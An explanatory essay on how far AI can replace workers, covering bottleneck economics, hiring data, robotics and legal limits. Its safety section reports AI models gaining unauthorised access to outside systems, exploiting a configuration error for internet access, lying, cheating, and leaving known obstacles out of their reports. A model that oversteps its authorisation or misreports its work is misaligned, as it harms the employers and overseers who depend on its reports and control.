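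Economists now often call such tasks weak links, since they limit the output of everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks. If those tasks account for a share *c* of GDP, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same result as the ceiling on the clerk's output. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3.

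Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that everything a remote worker could do on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. They calculate that automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18%, though their formula gives closer to 19%. The table extends the calculation.

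| Share automated with infinite productivity | Highest output for one worker | Highest output for the economy, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.0 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 19 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The figures for the economy are lower partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. The clerk spends her freed hours on her remaining tasks, but the workers in the calculation don't move to other work. If they did, output would rise further. Even so, the first 80% of automation only doubles output, and nearly all the possible gain comes from the last few percent.

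Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth has to wait until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. He reaches this conclusion even though he expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. In one, automation continues much as it has since 1950, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be on the current trend. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result shows where the model breaks down.

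These results are preliminary and depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. From its answers, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

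### When no bottleneck needs a person

The bottleneck argument no longer holds if AI and robots can do every essential task. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), predicts that labour may become "optional for the economy" if efforts to build AGI succeed. Jones and Tonetti's own model leads to the same outcome if machines eventually do every task, with all income going to the owners of capital. But if a few percent of tasks always need people, almost all income eventually goes to workers.

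So the disagreement is largely about how long the final bottlenecks will last. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti make them last too long. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model with them.

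Coey's first objection seems right for office work. If phone calls to suppliers were the last thing keeping thousands of clerks in their jobs, an AI company that could automate those calls would have a large market. But that incentive doesn't guarantee that any company will succeed, and it does little to automate tasks that need a person because the law requires one or the customer wants one.

The clerk's job could look secure until late in the process. In a firm with elastic demand, each new AI ability would make her more productive and could lead the firm to hire more clerks. Once the AI could also make the phone calls, the firm would no longer need any clerks. If a drop-in remote worker arrived before firms had adopted weaker agents, many offices would skip partial automation.

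### Could AI and ten people replace 35 White House economists?

*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) is one of the few detailed accounts of how this might work in a real office. Jason Furman, now a Harvard professor, ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) from 2013 to the start of 2017. In October 2026 he told Axios that if he had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. The reaction was generally negative, and he explained his choice in a post on 1 November.

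The CEA has about 35 staff, including roughly ten senior economists and ten junior ones. Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did under him. That would make each person about 3.5 times as productive, which is almost the same as the clerk's figure. This gain doesn't require AI to do everything, since people would still attend meetings, talk to Congress and the press, and test ideas on other economists.

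Furman also worked at the CEA as a junior under President Clinton, and he thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. Much of the rest was accompanying the chair, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips, and once finding him a new tie. By the formula, AI that did 95% of the work instantly could make a junior 20 times as productive. But a president can read only so many memos, so there would be almost no demand for 20 times as many. Someone else could also have found the tie, and leftover tasks protect a worker's job only if that worker has to be the one who does them.

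Some critics replied that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman answers that the chair spends most of their time briefing the president, testifying and persuading people, while even some senior economists mostly write analysis and email it to others. For the same reason, he thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which coordinates policy across the government, are probably safer than senior staff at the CEA. The two offices hire similar people, so a measure of AI exposure based on job titles would miss the difference.

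The economist Claudia Sahm, who once worked at the CEA, objects in Mint's *AI advising the White House?* that Furman focuses on the tasks and overlooks the mission, which is largely to stop bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, thought the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo at the CEA in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. Sahm says AI tends not to challenge bad ideas, and that staff economists do so more often than political appointees because they have less to lose. She has also found that junior staff who haven't absorbed every tenet of economics are often the best at noticing when something doesn't make sense.

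Sahm's most detailed example began when the president asked how, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans could be unable to cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff pulled every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the data work without improving the answer, because nobody had a good one yet.

Furman's evidence is mostly about output, such as a system he built that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. Comparing AI's memos with the CEA's old ones could show that AI writes as well, but not whether it would have sent the memo about the canal. Sahm's examples, though, are selected successes and don't show that the council needs 35 people to produce them. Nobody has tested either view by giving a small team with AI and a full staff the same requests, including some bad ideas.

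Furman and Sahm also make different assumptions about demand. Furman asks how many people it would take to reproduce the CEA's past work. Sahm would keep the staff and use the time saved to improve the advice, for instance by asking researchers whether they still believe the findings the CEA cites. In terms of the formula, she thinks the White House should want much more advice once good advice is cheaper, though it might not pay for more.

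They agree that replacing juniors would damage the supply of senior economists. One large technology company has tried changing junior jobs instead, according to the Harvard Gazette. Many of its senior engineers lacked experience in sales and product management, so new engineers now get regular introductions to both while still writing some software. This works best for firms that expect to keep the people they train, because firms that expect them to leave have less reason to pay for the training.

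### Are employers already hiring fewer people?

If AI is better at junior work, its first effect on jobs might be a fall in junior hiring. The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* updates their "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study with records from the payroll company ADP. In June 2026, employment among people aged 22–25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

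Since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Employment has also fallen among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but it has grown among experienced workers who rely on what they learned through practice. This fits Furman's account of his first job.

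However, *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices by 30% but not that of the most skilled workers. That should make novices more attractive to employers, at least while AI can't do the job without them.

The gap may also have causes other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the start of the hiring decline to between those two events. Another possible cause is remote work. Juniors learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic. Many of these occupations are also highly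 exposed to AI, since computer work suits both remote work and AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they control for remote work and interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. SIEPR reports that, with new controls, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms were using it. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the trends diverged before generative AI was widely used. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of the widening since 2024, but the data don't show how much.

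Unemployment among recent graduates in general reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. Among workers of all ages, though, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a Brookings review, judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

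Company announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Firms have blamed more layoffs on AI in 2026 than in 2025, but SIEPR notes that some seem to be reversing excessive hiring during the pandemic or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Investors may react better to a story about AI than to an admission of overstaffing. Announcements also leave out merged roles and jobs that firms decide not to fill, where human resources executives say AI's effects are clearer.

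Surveys of firms show that AI has had little effect on employment so far. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report any effect, and as many report gains as losses. A separate study found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. That doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

### What these data could not detect

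Chen expects a freeze on hiring to be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to detect, because people who lose jobs are easier to count than jobs that never existed. Comparing unemployment across occupations is especially likely to miss it. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate looking for a first accounting job is recorded as a café worker if they last worked in a café, or with no occupation if they have never worked, and doesn't add to unemployment among accountants.

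The national unemployment rate is even less sensitive. 300,000 graduates are roughly 0.2% of the US labour force, so if AI had kept that many out of work, the rate would be about 0.2 points higher. The interest-rate rises, the end of the pandemic and ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide a change of that size.

The data also lag behind the technology. The ADP records end in June 2026, five months before the best score on the Remote Labor Index reached 41.3%. Even perfect data on today's jobs wouldn't show what will happen once AI can do the remaining tasks, because automating 80% of a job can have the opposite effect to automating all of it. The Harvard economist Doug Elmendorf says the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the labour market in five, ten or fifteen years.

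Firms may also put off replacing people until a recession forces them to cut costs. Furman raised this possibility on 12 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. He fears that companies would not rehire after AI-related layoffs in a downturn. If firms do wait, stable employment during economic growth would be a poor guide to how many jobs they are keeping only because they have no urgent reason to cut them.

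## How long would it take to automate physical work?

The accounts clerk works mostly at a screen, but when an invoice and a delivery note disagree, she sometimes walks over to the warehouse and counts the boxes. An agent might still replace her by asking someone there to count them, but it could not replace that person.

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated from O\*NET data that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so roughly 100 million jobs require at least some manual work, physical presence or travel. Software alone could take over parts of many of these jobs, such as a nurse's paperwork, but automating the rest of the work requires machines that can act in the physical world.

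### Why is physical skill so hard for machines?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent. The paradox is a generalisation about which problems researchers had solved, so it is no basis for predicting how long the others will take. But the pattern still held in 2026. AI helped to solve famous problems in mathematics that year, while *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that no model it tested could sort objects by colour with a cheap robot arm in more than 10% of attempts.

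Touch is one reason physical work is hard to automate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), reports that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. According to the trade site The Robot Report, these receptors together measure force, slip, friction and texture, which lets people know to grip a heavy or slippery object harder. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips she still managed it but took about four times as long, so for this task at least, touch in the fingertips affected speed more than success.

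Training data is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has recorded what hands feel on anything like that scale. Developers often have to create their own data by operating a robot remotely and repeating a 10 to 30 second action hundreds of times. Three hundred 20-second recordings provide 100 minutes of data about one skill. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

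Practising in the real world is slow and expensive for robots. A coding agent can fail the same test a thousand times at almost no cost, whereas a robot learning to stack wine glasses will break some, and someone has to sweep them up and replace them. Simulation is much cheaper, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. But a simulator only approximates friction, soft fabric and worn parts, and a robot that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors will fail with real objects.

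Walking robots can also hurt people. Brooks explains that today's humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, which puts a lot of energy into a stiff, heavy machine that may still fall over. Videos of small humanoids understate the danger, since a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much. Pressing the usual emergency stop button cuts the power, which may make a balancing robot fall on someone. Lighter robots are safer, but they can't help an elderly person out of bed.

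### How a robot model works

Most leading systems are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that can already process images and text, then train it to control a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. Of these, 860 million belong to an "action expert" that turns the larger model's representation of the scene into movements.

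The model receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". It predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out some or all of them, and the model then looks again. In training, developers adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log π(a | o, C)

Here *a* is the next stretch of movements in a recording, *o* is the camera images and joint readings from just before it, and *C* is the context, including the instruction. π is the probability that the model gives to those movements. The model learns to do what the recorded robot did in the same situation.

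This causes trouble when the recordings differ. If half the operators reached round the left side of a cup and half round the right, a model that averaged their movements would knock the cup over. Ai and colleagues deal with this by adding details to the context, such as how fast the robot worked, whether it made a mistake, and a quality score from 1 to 5. The model can then learn from clumsy attempts and failures without copying them, because at run time users ask for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. A second model generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few moments later, which can show how to grasp a fridge door better than words can. The training data also includes videos of people.

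### Test results from 2026

| Source | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, June | Moving a pen, 20 trials per model | 70–95% |
| *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, June | Sorting objects by colour, 20 trials per model | 0–10% |
| *LM-X* (2026), August | Seven tasks on four types of robot, 20 trials each | 73.5% on average |
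| *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), October | Four tasks on real robots, including unscrewing a cap (70%) | 78.8% on average |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite*, October | Simulated simple tasks, seen in training | 80.8% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite*, October | Simulated multi-step tasks, seen in training | 60.0% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite*, October | Simulated multi-step tasks, not seen in training | 30.6% |

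These figures are for different tasks, so they can't be used as a ranking. For example, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, averaged 65.0% on the real tasks in *World Dreamer v5-lite* but 36.4% on those in *LM-X*. With 20 trials, a robot that succeeds three quarters of the time could easily score between 55% and 95% by chance. *LM-X* also gave every model extra training on each task before testing it, which a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't get.

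The simulated results are more relevant to replacing workers, because they separate the difficulty of doing several steps from the difficulty of doing an unfamiliar task. The model's success rate fell by about 21 percentage points between simple tasks and familiar tasks with several steps. On tasks it had not seen, the rate fell by another 29 points, which halved it. By contrast, a person who can load one brand of dishwasher can usually load another without much trouble.

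Ai and colleagues claim progress on this weakness. They report that π0.7 can fold laundry with a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, and load a sweet potato into an unfamiliar air fryer while a person coaches it step by step. It folded T-shirts as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. This is impressive as a test of whether skills transfer, but matching a first attempt with an awkward remote control is a much lower standard than matching a laundry worker.

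The same results are some evidence against Brooks's claim, made seven months earlier, that visual data can't possibly be enough for dexterity. π0.7 uses cameras and joint positions but no touch sensors, yet Ai and colleagues say it can peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine. The laundry results are weaker evidence, because Holson had already named laundry as a task that needs little sense of touch.

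### From demonstrations to paid work

A video of a robot doing a task doesn't show how many attempts it took, how closely the room matched the training data, or sometimes who was in control. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) complains that humanoid companies show videos of robots working on their own but have people control the robots remotely when visitors are in the room. He adds that the companies' plans for customers' homes all involve a remote operator. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, but his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the firms he criticises. Some leaders of those firms partly agree with him. In December 2025, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

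Humanoid sales have since grown quickly, but a robot that has been sold isn't necessarily doing anyone's job. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone, and also describes robots on trial factory lines. The three sources may use different definitions of a humanoid.

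They also disagree about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and data collection over the next five years, which implies that they haven't yet. A robot that dances at a shop opening might count as commercial in one survey and entertainment in the other.

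Ordinary industrial robots, most of which are arms fixed in place, have been in commercial use for about sixty years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, bringing the total to five million, more than double the number seven years earlier. These robots don't need human dexterity because firms rearrange the work to suit them. Brooks gives the example of sellers moving towards soft parcel packaging that suction cups can grab easily, so warehouse robots don't need fingers. Changes like this could automate many jobs before any robot has good hands. They help much less in homes, because people won't redesign their furniture for a robot.

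### Self-driving cars

Driving is probably the best guide to how physical work outside factories might be automated, because it has already gone through most of the stages. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) begins its history of self-driving cars in 1987, when Brooks attended a talk that showed one on a motorway near Munich. The idea caught the public's attention twenty years later, after a competition run by the US military's research agency. In 2012 Brooks rode safely along a Californian highway in a car from the predecessor of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent.

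By 2017 many executives were promising that such cars were imminent. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty of their predictions, eighteen of which had come due by the end of 2025. He says none has come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as fully self-driving if it sometimes gets advice from remote staff, as Waymo's cars do.

From a passenger's point of view, driverless taxis already exist, and they are spreading fast. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to the Greek report *Waymo* (Liberal.gr). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 American cities by 2 September. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,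 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

The rest of the industry is far behind. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox operated in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla's paid service in Austin still had an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla had promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then lowered the target to about 60. Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services outside the United States.

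Even Waymo is small compared with the job it would have to automate. In March it was giving rides at a rate of 26 million a year, whereas Uber completed 13.5 billion trips in 2025. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in March, each giving about 24 rides a day. At that rate, it would need roughly 1.5 million cars to match Uber, so its fleet would have to double nine times.

The main technical reason driverless cars took almost forty years to get this far is that they struggled with unusual situations. In November 2025, for example, a Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back. He stood in front of the car and made it reverse, but it tried twice more. He thinks it eventually called for help and a remote worker pointed it in the other direction. He says any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

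A single event can also make many self-driving cars need human help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but unlike human drivers, they sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go, and the staff could not answer all the requests in time. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

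Before Waymo runs driverless cars in a new area, it also has to map and test the streets with human drivers, as it did between San Francisco and San Jose. Regulators or a loss of public trust can stop a company at any point. Cruise suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

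Replacing a taxi driver also creates new costs. A driver closes the doors, cleans the seats and notices a passenger who needs help. Waymo pays people around $20 through an app for tasks such as closing a door that a customer left open, and it also pays for cleaners, chargers and remote staff. Its Californian cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Brooks believes that how often people have to intervene will determine whether the business makes a profit.

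The history of driverless cars gives some support to both sides. It took decades to get from a convincing demonstration to a reliable service, which is a reason not to base forecasts on robot videos. But once the service worked, rides grew tenfold in less than two years, so the earlier slow progress was a poor guide to later growth. Brooks himself expected slower progress. In 2018 he predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now accepts that San Francisco got something that looks and feels like one eight years before that, although with remote help and less choice of stops. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year, and it passed that number by September.

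### How many years of doubling would it take?

Suppose robots could do physical work well today. Manufacturers would still have to build them, and unlike software, each copy needs motors, bearings, sensors and a battery. The table estimates when there would be enough humanoids to do the 100 million American jobs that people can't do from home. It assumes that:

- manufacturers make 50,000 robots in 2026, about what Counterpoint expects;
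- each robot lasts five years;
- each robot works as fast and as well as a person;
- all of them go to the United States.

The job needs 100 million robots if they work the same hours as people, or about 33 million if they work 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three 40-hour workweeks.

| Growth in annual production | Basis | About 100 million robots | 33 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | Slightly below Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 | 2036 | 2035 |
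| 70% | Smart Analytics Global's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 | 2039 | 2037 |
| 38% | Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over eight years | 2047 | 2043 |
| 11% | Installations of industrial robots in 2025 | 2086 | 2075 |

The growth rate affects the result far more than any other input. If the Chinese industry body's count is right and manufacturers are making twice as many robots, the first date moves by only one year. Growth forecasts are uncertain even a few months ahead. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley recently raised its forecast for Chinese shipments this year from 28,000 to 50,000.

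It would be extraordinary for production to keep doubling until 2036, when factories would make 51 million humanoids, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world produces in a year. Brooks calls even Falcon 9's 38% growth rate very high for any complex technology to sustain, so if robots follow other hardware, the 2040s are a more natural guess than the 2030s. However, car makers could convert existing factories to make humanoids, an option rocket companies didn't have.

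Five years is a reasonable guess at a robot's working life. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, an upper-body robot his former company sold to factories, that ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down in late 2025. At 120 hours a week, that would be 5.6 years. A walking robot puts more strain on its joints and might wear out sooner. It would also need a fresh battery many times a day, because current batteries last minutes rather than hours, according to Brooks.

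The price of a robot may matter less than the cost of supervising it. A $30,000 humanoid that works 120 hours a week for five years would cost about 96 cents an hour before repairs and electricity. If one person paid $20 an hour has to supervise every four robots, that adds $5 an hour to the cost of each. If the robot also works at a quarter of a person's speed, it would cost almost $24 to do what a person does in an hour, and many employers would then prefer a person.

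### Could AI build its own robots?

Some people at AI companies expect robots to lag behind superhuman software by only a few years. Aschenbrenner's reasoning in *Situational Awareness* was that robotics is mainly a machine learning problem rather than a hardware problem, so automated AI researchers would probably solve it. In factories, AI would first direct human workers, and later robots would do everything.

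π0.7 supports part of this argument, because better training methods made more of existing data and existing robots. Superhuman researchers could presumably go much further, designing better hands and simulators as well as control software. They could also plan factories and find new suppliers. But some steps take a fixed amount of time. Finding out whether a new joint survives 35,000 hours of use takes four years of running it day and night, unless a test that wears it out faster gives a reliable answer. Recording what hands feel in a million homes means getting sensors into those homes.

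Faster growth in production would also save only a few years. Suppose production doubles every year until 2029, and AI then cuts the doubling time to six months. The number of robots would reach 100 million in late 2033 instead of 2036. If robots can't do the work until 2032, it may not be worth building them at that scale before then, in which case both dates would be later.

Brooks expects automating physical work to take far longer. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and says technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different. His warning is fair, but he doesn't address the argument about AI researchers, since no earlier technology could do research on its own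 shortcomings. His dexterity forecast is more useful because it concerns a specific ability and could be proved wrong within a few years.

Aschenbrenner's intermediate stage, in which AI directs people, could begin long before robots are ready. An apprentice electrician with a camera and an earpiece could follow instructions from an AI that diagnoses faults better than her boss does. Experience would then be worth less, but physical labor could be worth more, because it would be the bottleneck for everything that cheap software had made possible.

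## How do safety, law and public acceptance limit what AI may do?

Even if an AI agent could do all of the accounts clerk's work and her employer had already connected it to the ledger, it might not replace her. Its developer could restrict its use because it sometimes does things nobody authorised. The law could require people to make some decisions, or suppliers and colleagues could refuse to deal with it.

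### Can an agent be trusted to stay within its instructions?

An AI agent that takes over a clerk's job of making payments has to be trustworthy as well as competent, just as the clerk did. If a manager tells it to hold a payment, it has to do so, even if it finds a clever way to clear the backlog. It also has to report when something goes wrong.

Developers also have to worry about failures that are too rare to bother any one customer. If an agent oversteps its instructions on one task in 10,000, a company that gives it 1,000 invoices a month would see this about once a year and might accept it. Across 10,000 such companies, it would happen about 33 times a day.

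In 2026, test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems without permission, and both companies slowed some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

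OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security first and cut off internet access.

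OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided in late September to hold it back. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. So OpenAI withheld a model that was probably closer to replacing workers because it was not trustworthy enough to work alone.

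About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. We can't tell how much of the problem it had fixed. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is a serious fault for an employer. If an agent reports that the month-end accounts are finished and doesn't mention three missing delivery notes, the manager has no reason to look for them.

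Anthropic also said, in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself.

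All of these delays were short. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months and each day of pause delays progress by a day, an 11-day pause sets progress back by about a tenth of a doubling and a seven-week pause by about two fifths. These delays are small compared with the twenty-year differences between forecasts. A company that could not fix the fault might have to wait much longer, but so far OpenAI has judged after a few weeks that it had done enough.

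Developers can also release a model with restrictions. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the top level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company released it on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful use. Such protections may stop the public version from doing parts of a job that the underlying model could do. For example, they might block work for a security tester hired to break into a client's network, because that work looks much like an attack.

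### Which tasks does the law keep with a person?

Laws rarely protect a whole job. More often, they require a person to make or check a particular decision.

| Rule | What stays with a person | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Checking and confirming a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker | Flag the worker and recommend the decision |
| California, AB 1979 | The clinical judgement of a licensed professional | Advise that professional |
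| California's rule for lawyers | At least part of core legal work, such as drafting briefs | Help with that work |
| EU, high-risk uses | Overseeing the system and overriding it when necessary | Rank job applicants or assess borrowers |

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) stresses that a manager can't just approve what the system recommends.

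According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the text was final, when an employer relies mainly on the system, the manager reviewing its output must investigate independently and look for supporting evidence, such as personnel files, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. If the manager can't confirm the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not act on it.

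This duty is real but takes little time. A company that has 50 such cases a year and spends four hours on each needs 200 hours of human work, about a tenth of a full-time job.

The act also does not stop the clerk's manager from dismissing her and giving her work to an AI agent, as long as the manager makes the decision. A second law, SB 951, addresses layoffs caused by AI, but it only requires disclosure. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that employers must add information about AI to the notices they already give before large layoffs, if AI caused the job losses wholly or substantially. A company that replaces one clerk would not have to send such a notice.

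Rules for licensed professions go further and reserve some of the work for humans. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A doctor would still have to make the decision even if an AI diagnosed patients better than any doctor.

How much legal work a new California law protects from AI depends on its wording. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the law bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. But Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* quotes the ban as being on "fully handing over" such work. If a lawyer can comply by spending two hours correcting an AI's draft instead of ten hours writing her own, the law keeps a lawyer on every case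 but lets the firm do the same work with far fewer lawyers.

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, evaluating workers and scoring people's creditworthiness. Employers and banks that use AI for these purposes must assign trained people to oversee it who can override or stop it. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

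### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

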